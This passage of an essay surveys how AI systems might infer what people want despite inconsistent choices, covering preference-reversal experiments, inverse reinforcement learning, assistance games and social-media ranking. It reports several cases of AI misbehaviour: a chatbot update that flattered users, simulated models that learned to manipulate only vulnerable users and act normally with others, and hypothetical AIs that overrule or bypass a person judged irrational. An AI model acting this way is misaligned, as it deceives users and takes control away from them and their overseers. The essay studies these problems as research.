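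A person can be just as impatient without being inconsistent. If he halved the value of everything for each day of delay, he would choose 10 today over 15 tomorrow, and he would also choose 10 in ten days over 15 in eleven, because the extra ten days would shrink both values by the same factor. The inconsistency comes from being much more impatient about today than about next week.

An apple and a chocolate bar can be available at the same moment but give their benefits at different times. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, illustrate this with a simpler rule, under which any benefit that isn't immediate counts for half. Suppose that chocolate gives 100 units of benefit when eaten and 100 later, and an apple gives 25 when eaten and 200 later. To someone choosing on the spot, the chocolate is worth 100 + 50 = 150 and the apple 25 + 100 = 125. If the person chooses in advance,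 all the benefits lie in the future and count for half, so the apple is worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100.

They tested this on 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. An experimenter offered each person a free snack in a week's time and asked which one to bring. The choice was between fruit on one side and chocolate bars, crisps or nuts on the other. A week later the experimenter came back with all the snacks and asked again, pretending to have no record of the first answer. Each time, some people chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry.

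| State when choosing in advance | State a week later | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 11 of 50 | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 23 of 50 | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 28 of 50 | 69% |
| Full | Full | 37 of 50 | 62% |

Of the 99 people who planned to eat fruit, about 70 changed their minds. Of the 101 who planned on an unhealthy snack, only about five switched to fruit. If people were just fickle, they would have switched in both directions at similar rates.

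Misjudging their future hunger can't fully explain why people changed their choices. People who were hungry at both times knew how hungry they would be, and most of those who had planned on fruit still abandoned it. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, since they were willing to demand self-control of themselves next week but not today.

Hunger affected the advance choices as well as the immediate ones, so it is too simple to say that the advance choice expressed the larger goal of staying healthy and the immediate choice a passing want. Among people who would be full when the snack arrived, 37 of the 50 who had just eaten planned on fruit, compared with 28 of the 50 who were hungry when they chose. Nobody asked the 70 who switched whether they regretted it. Many participants felt that they ought to take the snack they had first chosen,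 until the experimenters reminded them that they could have anything. This is some evidence that they gave the plan authority, though they may only have thought it polite to keep to an order already placed.

One reason to prefer the view from a distance is that a person may hold it for longer. In the example with 10 and 15, the man prefers the larger reward on every day until the last one. But the last day is when he has to go without. People also make plans from a distance that are too strict, such as never eating cake again, and somebody who breaks such a plan at his daughter's wedding may be seeing things more clearly than when he made it.

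### Which side people take

Researchers can find out which side people are on by showing them the inconsistency and letting them fix it. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this in 1971 with 11 of the men who had reversed their preferences when playing for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter explained how to take money from them by selling them the risky bet, swapping it for the safe one and buying that back for less. Two refused to change anything. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, a student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but asked 500 points or more for the risky bet and 400 for the safe one. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

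Some people will give in to an experimenter who keeps pressing, so this is weak evidence. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a gentler method. They first asked people which of several rules of rational choice (axioms), such as transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. The participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had picked, they could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both as they were. In the laboratory, 60% had picked all six standard rules. Nearly two-thirds picked none of the control rules, which were included to catch people who would agree to anything. Many participants whose choices broke a rule they had picked then revised those choices to fit it, so they saw the original choices as mistakes.

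Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball found something similar when they questioned Cornell students about imaginary retirement investments. After the students saw where their answers conflicted and reconsidered them, they were on average more consistent with every rule except one about regret.

Regret also matters in the best-known case of people refusing to be corrected. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He then offered them a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, which is the first choice with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Under the rule of independence, removing what two options share should not change which one you prefer. Yet many people take the certain million in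 the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. They can explain this by saying that ending up with nothing would feel much worse after turning down a certain fortune.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for and against this rule. Many who had broken it kept breaking it after reading the case for following it. For decades researchers took this to mean that such choices reflect what people really want. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results seriously challenged that view.

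The challenge has had a mixed reception. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* reports a similar experiment in which people picked the standard rules significantly less often. Those who broke a rule were also more likely to keep the choice and drop the rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes work by Humphrey and Kruse, whose participants often stood by choices that broke a rule and considered them reasonable in the circumstances. Critics suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design makes the rules look more compelling than they are. This is plausible, because people who have just agreed to a rule in the abstract may revise their choices partly to avoid looking silly.

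Even the favourable results show only that people who revise their choices care about not contradicting themselves, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to help them. The results don't show that people have a larger goal that settles which way to revise. The academic with three contracts, for example, could become consistent by giving up any one of his three preferences, such as his liking for titles or his liking for money.

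### Career and family

The claim that larger goals conflict less with one another is the hardest of the three to test, and experiments so far have barely addressed it. The research on stability gives one reason to doubt it. Much of that research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones conflict, as ambition does with concern for others. The theory therefore implies that some of people's stable values are in lasting conflict with each other.

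Larger goals may also look harmonious only because people state them vaguely. "Do well at work" and "be a good parent" don't clash until a firm in another city offers a mother a promotion in the month her son starts school. Momentary preferences are specific, such as wanting one snack rather than another, so conflicts between them are easier to see. Comparing them with vaguely stated goals is therefore a little unfair.

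Conflicting goals can still be coherent. The mother may want two things she can't fully have together, yet know how much of one she would give up for the other. An economist could then represent her preferences as a single consistent ranking. She would be incoherent if she turned down an extra $10,000 a year because it meant working one evening a week, then accepted $5,000 for working two.

Deciding how many dollars an evening with her children is worth is much like pricing a bet or a bottle of wine. If a social security number can triple what people will pay for the wine, the first salary she hears seems likely to affect the value she puts on her evenings. This is an extrapolation, and people may take more care over their children than over wine. But making a larger goal specific requires the kind of judgement that people made worst in the experiments.

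Vague goals do have one advantage. Each can be satisfied in many ways, so a single option is more likely to satisfy two of them. Suppose Fred wants to work on the water and support his family. Buying a fishing boat would conflict with keeping the house, but a job on the ferry could satisfy both of his broader goals. An AI that is good at finding such options could reconcile a person's larger goals more often than he can himself, even if it never learns how he would trade one off against another.

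### A consistent chooser inside

Economists who want to help people choose better often imagine that beneath a person's mistakes is a rational agent with consistent preferences. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this view because they saw no psychological evidence that such an "inner rational agent" exists. They called the attempt to recover the agent's preferences by removing errors "preference purification".

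Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake if the cake is at the front and fruit if the fruit is. If he had perfect logic and unlimited attention, he would know that the display was swaying him, but logic wouldn't determine how strongly he should want cake. He might go on wanting whatever was in front of him without making any error of reasoning. So if an economist says the man's true preference is for fruit, that preference comes from the economist.

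This is a strong objection to anyone who treats every inconsistency as a mistake. It does not apply to Fred's request for box A, where correcting one false belief leaves a clear wish. The man in the cafeteria has no such belief to correct. Some of the experiments fall between these two cases. For example, the student who asks a higher price for the bet he likes less has at least miscalculated, and can see the mistake when somebody points it out.

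A person also doesn't need a consistent chooser inside him to become more consistent. The six men who changed their bids after a little persuasion ended up with answers that fitted together. They may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or made up their minds for the first time. Which of these happened probably doesn't matter much to the men, but it matters for an AI, because the AI can't discover the result of a decision that a person has yet to make, and explaining the problem to him may influence the result.

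*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay based mostly on ideas of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, applies a related criticism to AI alignment. Researchers speak of aligning an AI with a human as if the human's own goals were aligned with each other. Kulveit models a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with some mechanism that turns what the parts want into actions. "What the person wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce.

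Either reading can go wrong. Suppose you ask an AI to make you more productive at work, and it acts on the mechanism's output, which is your request. It notices that you would get more done if you stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art, so it tries to make you stop. Now suppose you ask for help choosing a holiday with your partner, and the AI acts on the mechanism's parts. It simulates years of your inner debates and concludes that you stay with him only because you are afraid of living alone, so it books a horrible holiday to provoke a quarrel that will end the relationship.

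The holiday is the more troubling of the two for anyone who wants an AI to serve larger goals, since the AI may even be right. It has given the wishes behind the request all the authority and the request none. (On Yudkowsky's measure of distance, the result would also be very hard to explain to the person who asked.)

Kulveit doubts that a person's second-order desires could settle which part should win, because there may be many combinations of wants and wants about wants that support each other. For example, Fred could become an ambitious man who approves of ambition, or a contented man who approves of contentment. He would endorse himself in either case, and nothing in either combination shows that it is the real Fred.

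Giving all the parts of a person more computing power and letting them bargain would favour the parts whose wishes are easy to work out, a result Kulveit calls "somewhat cruel". Kulveit cites a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine makes the best possible trade-offs between them, it must over time give more weight to whichever party best predicts what the machine observes. A part whose wishes are easy to work out has an advantage because it has more effort left over for understanding the world. Fred's wish to be a good father could therefore lose influence simply because it is harder to work out than his wish for money.

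Kulveit offers this only as a toy model, and nobody has counted the parts of a person or written down the mechanism. The model makes it harder to assume that a powerful AI will resolve a person's inner conflicts by itself, because somebody first has to decide what would count as resolving them. It doesn't show that people are too divided to help. Kulveit thinks CEV at least aims at the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could build.

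### Helping somebody who goes in circles

Yudkowsky's reply to this kind of worry is that incoherent people are still easy enough to help. His example is the person whose preferences among pizza toppings go in a circle, and for whom he suggested several decent ways of choosing one. Arbital also lists some responses that would plainly not help:

- refusing to deal with the person until his preferences form a consistent ranking;
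- giving him green peppers, which you like and he ranks below onions, pineapple and mushrooms;
- giving him pepperoni because it would taste best to him, although he is a vegetarian.

The example of the vegetarian gives some support to following people's larger goals. He would enjoy the taste of pepperoni, but nearly everyone can see that his decision not to eat meat should come first.

The same page deals with two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. You can bring a kind they both like or, if there isn't one, a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin if you have to. You can treat the parts of a single person the same way. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who objects that this isn't real help, because the wishes behind it were never coherent, has misunderstood what helping is.

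This seems right, though limited. Infante and his colleagues may be correct that the man in the cafeteria has no true preference between cake and fruit, but he would still rather not have food poisoning. An AI can do him considerable good by protecting him from harms he unambiguously wants to avoid.

The suggestions are less useful when they disagree, as they do for the office workers in Amsterdam. One of them will probably end up with chocolate if an AI lets him choose on the spot or goes by what he will enjoy most in the next five minutes. If it asks what he would want after hearing how people like him plan on fruit and then switch, he may well say the apple. None of these answers does much harm when the choice is a free snack, but flipping a coin would be a strange way to help with the promotion in another city, because the mother would want some reason for the result.

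An AI could ask the person how to handle the conflict between his choices, which the experimenters in Amsterdam did not do. On Monday, it could ask what it should do if he orders fruit for Friday and then asks for chocolate. But his answer will depend on when it asks. On Monday he is likely to tell it to hold him to the fruit, and on Friday to let him have the chocolate. So whoever chooses when the AI asks also partly decides which of his wishes it follows.

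## Can wants be inferred from inconsistent behaviour?

If a person's answer depends on when the AI asks, perhaps the AI should rely less on her answers and more on what she does over several months. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out a method for this, *inverse reinforcement learning*, in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine learns to score well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches somebody act and tries to work out the reward function.

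To infer what people want from their behaviour, the machine has to assume something about how they turn wants into actions. The usual assumption is that they are more likely to choose an option the more it is worth to them, and that their mistakes are random.

Suppose Nora is on a diet, and her office kitchen offers cake and apples every afternoon. An AI initially assigns equal probability to her wanting cake and her wanting to be healthy, and assumes she picks what she wants nine times in ten. On Monday she eats cake, so the odds that she wants cake rise to 9 to 1. If she eats cake on all five workdays that week, the odds reach 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

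But Nora may want to be healthy and still give in almost every time she sees a cake. If the AI had assumed that a health-seeking dieter eats cake nine times in ten when it is in front of her, the five cakes would have left the odds even. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's mistakes are often systematic, and that a machine that treats them as random will draw the wrong conclusion from each repetition.

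### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed a version in which the machine takes part instead of just watching. In an *assistance game*, a human and a machine both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The machine starts with a range of guesses and revises them after everything the human does or says. It therefore has a reason to ask questions, and the human has a reason to teach it.

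An AI that is unsure what Nora wants also has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it is considering throwing out the cake before she arrives. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would be glad, worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would be annoyed, worth −10. If it acts without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it tells her the plan and she stops it whenever she would be annoyed, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of argument to show why a machine unsure of its goal might let a person switch it off.

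But the argument depends on Nora being a good judge of what she wants. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. An AI that thinks she is wrong about herself that often will throw out the cake without asking. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot serving a person's preferences should not always obey that person if they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a robot would take control away from the person.

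So a great deal depends on how the AI decides which of Nora's choices are mistakes.

### Many wants fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, represents what she wants. Her planner, p, turns wants into actions, and contains all her good sense, bad habits and biases. Her behaviour, π, is the result of applying the planner to the reward:

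p(R) = π

They then make the AI's task as easy as they can by letting it know exactly what Nora would do in every situation. The AI still can't work out R, because many combinations of planner and reward produce the same π.

| What Nora wants | How she chooses | What she eats |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | She always takes the option she values most. | Cake |
| Health | She always takes the option she values least. | Cake |
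| Nothing | She eats cake whatever her reward function is. | Cake |
| Health | She plans sensibly, but gives in when she sees cake. | Cake |

Nora's behaviour is consistent with every row, though most people who know any dieters would pick the last one. It is also consistent with any other reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π would have her eat cake whatever she wanted.

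An AI can't solve the problem just by asking a person what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour. She might say "I want to be healthy" because she does and is honest about it, or because she wants cake and her doctor's approval.

The potential harm is large. An AI's regret is how far its results fall short of the best it could have done for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. Without an assumption about Nora's planner, the AI cannot rule that reward function out.

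### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. It seems contrived to suppose that Nora wants to be healthy but always picks whatever is worst for her. Perhaps an AI could reject such explanations as too complicated.

Surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them both. If a pair fits Nora, applying the planner to the reward reproduces her behaviour. So the program for that pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces her behaviour alone.

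The odd explanations are almost that short, because each adds only a few lines of code to a description of Nora's behaviour. If she wants nothing, the description is the planner and the reward is zero. If she wants exactly what she does, the reward gives one point to each action in the description, and the planner picks the action with the most points. If she always picks the worst action, the reward takes away a point for each action in the description, and the planner picks the action with the lowest score.

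Reversing signs also creates a rival to the sensible explanation. Put a minus sign in front of her reward, and another in front of her planner, so that it treats every reward as its opposite. The two cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Nora sometimes eats cake and sometimes eats an apple. The sensible explanation is that she wants to be healthy and sometimes fails by eating cake, but an AI could also infer that she wants to be unhealthy and sometimes fails by eating an apple. Written as programs, the two explanations differ by little more than two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity gives the AI almost no reason to choose one over the other.

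Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones. It has to include how strong each of Nora's biases is and when it affects her. It also has to reflect somebody's view of what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, an AI that prefers simple explanations will prefer the wrong ones. Even if they are wrong, it will have trouble telling the sensible explanation from its reverse.

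The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as "take the largest" take little code. Somebody could design a language that expressed the sensible explanation in a single character, but they would need to know the explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

People work out what their friends want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would need some of these assumptions too, and it can't learn them just by watching people.

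### Assumptions that could break the tie

One option is to tell the AI which biases to expect. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman have written programs that infer a person's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. Such a program could use choices that Nora makes in advance. Suppose that on five occasions she orders an apple for the following week, then eats cake when the day comes. If the AI assumes that she plans accurately nine times in ten but that nearly everybody gives in to a cake they can see, the odds are about 59,000 to 1 that she wants health.

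It could instead assume that people order fruit in advance to look virtuous and show what they want when the food arrives. The same ten choices would then give odds of 59,000 to 1 that she wants cake. I find the first assumption more plausible for most dieters, but the ten choices don't support it over the other.

Another option is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She might want his money and have worked out the odds, or she might want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her move is the same either way, but her reasoning is different. An AI that could follow her reasoning could tell which she wanted, provided it knew what the parts of her thinking stood for.

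Armstrong built on this idea in a 2019 research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions and the method.

His main assumption is that a preference is a comparison somebody makes in her own head. When Nora imagines being fitter and prefers that to how she is now, that counts as a "partial preference", because it compares two situations that differ in one respect. The AI would collect many of these, partly by working out how she would answer short hypothetical questions that don't lead her into an unusual state of mind. It would weight each one by how strongly she feels it, give less weight to those about situations far from ordinary life, and add them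 up.

Her second-order desires would change the weights. Suppose her liking for cake has a weight of 6 and her wish for health a weight of 4, so cake wins. If she also wishes that sweet things had less hold on her, the AI might halve the weight of the cake to 3, and health would win. But if it cut the weight by only a quarter, to 4.5, cake would still win. (The numbers are invented, but somebody would have to choose real ones.)

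This breaks the tie, because a Nora who wants nothing would not make such comparisons. Armstrong acknowledges that treating them as her preferences is a choice that no observation requires. The agenda also needs a way to identify concepts such as "fitter" in a human brain. He put the chance that this route could lead to a safe AI at only 10% or a little more. He also suggested that an AI might have to nudge people towards the preferences it had inferred for them, since they might reject those preferences simply because a machine had announced them.

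### One user, two selves

Online platforms already infer wants from behaviour, mostly from what people click on and how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what would happen if a company sincerely tried to make its users happy but assumed that their behaviour shows what they want. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest is hoping the host will take the bowl away.

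Their model gives each user two selves. After each post or video, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self gets a value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Time spent elsewhere is worth W per item. On average, the length of a visit and its benefit to the considered self are:

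length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the items that the considered self wanted, and the part with p covers those the user sees after it has had enough. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
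| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.95, each visit would leave the user worse off, so her considered self would never open the app. A company that kept making its content more moreish would see use almost triple and then suddenly stop. In this example, use peaks at 15 items per visit, the point where the benefit to the user reaches zero.

Use can also rise because the content has improved. With no moreishness and q = 0.9, she would see 10 items and gain 20. With q = 0.8 and p = 5/6, she would also see 10 items but gain only 5. A company that knows only the length of her visits can't distinguish these cases. It also can't just remove everything moreish, because such content may also be more valuable to the considered self. In that case, more moreishness can increase the benefit up to a point, beyond which it does harm.

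Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to this model. Kleinberg and colleagues start from the normative assumption that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. That assumption is reasonable for somebody who regrets watching three hours of videos, but the company can't derive it from the viewing alone.

### Ratings and regrets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how far people's choices differ from their stated wants, using 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected, largely by predicting what the user would react to, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they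 wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

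These differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Survey answers are also an imperfect record of what people want, since people may like to think of themselves as above angry tweets. The study shows that the two measures disagree, but someone still has to decide which to trust.

Chatbots have a similar problem, because companies train them partly on users' ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In two posts, in April and May, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

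Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. This is the company's own account of an update that combined several changes, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. It does show that a company may withdraw a product within a week even if it pleased people in a trial. Kazeev and Phan describe the same gap for honesty, which users say they value highly but don't reliably reward in the moment.

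In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used an AI model to find conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about subjects such as relationships.

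Users gave higher ratings than average to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. But when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted judgement or carried out a distorted action, for example by sending a message that Claude had written for him, ratings fell below average, and some users expressed regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still tended to rate the conversations favourably. Few people rate their conversations, so these results may not apply to everyone.

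### When the AI changes the want

So far, Nora's wants have stayed the same while the AI tried to identify them. But an AI that chooses her snacks for a month may also change her tastes. Suppose that today she values a month of fruit at 5 and a month of cake at 3, but after a month of cake she would value cake at 9 and fruit at 1. The AI should give her fruit if it goes by her tastes today, but cake if it goes by the tastes she would have after a month of cake. If it is trying to get the highest rating at the end of the month, it will give her cake, because she would rate the cake 9 and the fruit only 5.

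In their 2024 work on changing and influenceable reward functions, Micah Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as part of the world that the AI can affect, and show that standard training methods can reward an AI for changing what people want. They also compared eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences, and found that each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the AI too cautious. One cautious rule lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Nora's case, the AI could not give her cake if doing nothing left her with fruit, because her present self would object. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that this rule would often stop the AI from acting in real situations.

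Kanwal and Tran consider some influence unavoidable and want to limit it. One limit is "reflective endorsement". The AI judges everything that has happened by the preferences the person ends up with, and her dissatisfaction must stay below some threshold. This limit alone would let the AI turn Nora into a contented cake eater, since she would have no complaints at the end. They therefore add other limits, including on manipulation and on conflict between her passing wants and her longer-term values. They present this as a starting point for further work, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as manipulation.

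Experiments on social media offer some evidence of how much existing systems change what people want. In a well-known experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing the emotional content of their feeds had a very small effect on the emotions in their own posts. Other researchers changed the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how users felt about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues point out that such experiments can't detect a slower effect, in which people start writing different posts once they learn what the algorithm rewards.

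A system trained directly on approval may learn to target the people who are easiest to influence. In simulations that Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran in 2024, language models trained on user feedback learned to identify the simulated users who responded well to manipulation, manipulate them, and behave normally with the rest. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, so an average over all users could easily hide the problem.

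### Asking differently

The simplest remedy is to ask people what they want and give their answers more weight than their clicks. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking about twenty tweets for each participant, based on whether the participant had said they wanted to see more like each tweet. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side, so the selection contained fewer attacks on the user's own side and about as many on their opponents.

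They also tried breaking ties by hostility, so when a user liked two tweets equally, the less hostile one came first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but the researchers had added a value of their own to the users' answers. They had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked, so a real platform might get different results.

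Platforms have tried similar methods with real users. In 2024 Tom Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with people from industry and universities, reported that ranking items by survey answers about them as well as by engagement can keep more users coming back than ranking by engagement alone. However, such changes have rarely affected satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

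Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking about regret. A company could ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they did. In the table above, a user of content with a moreishness of 0.9 wants to see 5 items and sees 14. The company could also ask how satisfied people were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues did not test these proposals on a platform. They also warn against simply minimising regret, because somebody who never opens the app has no regret.

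Asking people for their judgement later has had some success in experiments. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained AI advisers for tasks such as helping customers in an online shop. Advisers trained on immediate ratings could learn to make customers feel good about a purchase that didn't meet their needs. Other advisers were trained on ratings given after the raters had seen a simulated outcome of the advice. These advisers served people's goals considerably better, including in tests with human participants.

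Later ratings are most useful when the person has since found out something that the AI didn't control. A shopper who needs a particular feature can see whether the product has it, whatever the adviser said. Nora would have to wait years to learn how the cake had affected her health, and by then her tastes might have changed too. Users in Sharma's study who regretted sending a message had often seen how it turned out, but those who had taken on a false belief were still using that belief to judge the conversation.

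## Does idealising a person give one answer, and should it bind them?

Nora's opinion of a month of cake is worth more a year later only if she has learned something since and the AI hasn't changed her tastes. The most useful opinion would come from a Nora who knew everything relevant about cake, her health and herself. She doesn't exist, so an AI would have to predict what she would say. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether such a prediction could show what is good for a person, and most of their objections apply to extrapolated volition too.

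### The well-informed adviser

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. John Rawls proposed in 1971 that a person's good is the plan they would choose after reflecting carefully on what it would be like to carry out each plan. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing desires one at a time. A desire passes if it survives when the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts, a procedure Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy".

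These theories deal easily with simple mistakes. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson imagine someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water. It holds bleach, and he would lose the desire if he knew. But someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, and his fully informed self already knows the time, so he has no desire to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. The informed self then acts as an adviser, and Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) calls such accounts "Ideal Advisor" theories.

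Michael Smith used a similar adviser in 1994 to explain what a person has reason to do, and expected fully rational advisers to agree with one another. Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" of 1952 is less similar. He is a single impartial judge who knows all the facts and whose reactions settle what is morally right for everybody, whereas Nora's adviser is free to favour Nora.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing that a person's good should depend on something in that person. If her good had no connection with her motives, she might ask why she should care about it. Defining her good through an imaginary adviser with full information keeps that connection but removes the motives that rest on ignorance.

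In a paper with Louie Helm, Muehlhauser recommended theories of this kind as a promising approach to machine ethics. He and Williamson use "personal CEV" for the extrapolation of one person's volition, which an AI might have to carry out before it could combine the wishes of humanity. They point out that the philosophers' definitions of a person's good have to work in every case, while an AI would use personal CEV only to estimate what is good for someone, and an estimate can be somewhat wrong and still be useful.

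### Living every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". His main argument concerns what an adviser would have to know. Suppose Fred could become a fisherman who never leaves his bay, a touring musician or a monk, and his adviser has to rank these lives. (The lives are invented, but the steps are Sobel's.)

1. A description isn't enough to judge some lives. To know what the monk's life is like, the adviser has to live it.
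2. Living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who remembers playing to full stadiums can't find out what the bay is like for a man who has never been anywhere else.
3. So the adviser must forget each life before he starts the next, and get all the memories back at the end.
4. Once he has them back, he sees each life from a position that nobody who led it was ever in. He remembers the fisherman's contentment alongside the stadiums, and it may no longer look like contentment.

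Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser mad. Requiring a sane adviser may not help, because anyone who stayed sane might be too different from Fred to speak for him. Fred's outlook also changes with age, so a fully informed Fred of twenty may disagree with a fully informed Fred of sixty. Choosing one age looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to compare how much each of them cares.

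Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), concludes that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Fred may care about things as he does partly because he has one life and doesn't know how it will turn out.

The force of this argument depends on how good the adviser has to be. Gwern Branwen reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism* and points out that it assumes an adviser who never errs. An adviser who may sometimes err can work with incomplete knowledge. One of Branwen's readers compared Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, with Bob, who spends it losing a fight with angry baboons, and had no trouble saying whose day was better. Someone replied that recognising one computer program that will stop doesn't solve the general problem of telling which programs stop. That's true, and it matters to a philosopher who wants a complete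 definition, but an AI trying to help Fred can do a great deal of good using only the easy comparisons.

It's also unclear that the adviser should take on the feelings of whoever leads each life. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently Yudkowsky, points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea. He doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin, and would rather the adviser judged possible lives by his present values, which include concern for his future selves. He admits that this mostly moves Sobel's problem elsewhere. Someone still has to explain how an adviser can care about Fred the monk without adopting the monk's outlook.

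### Better off dead

Sobel also worries that a perfected adviser might decide the actual person would be better off dead. Fred is content with his life, but the adviser is used to so much more that it could see his life the way a healthy person sees the prospect of severe brain damage.

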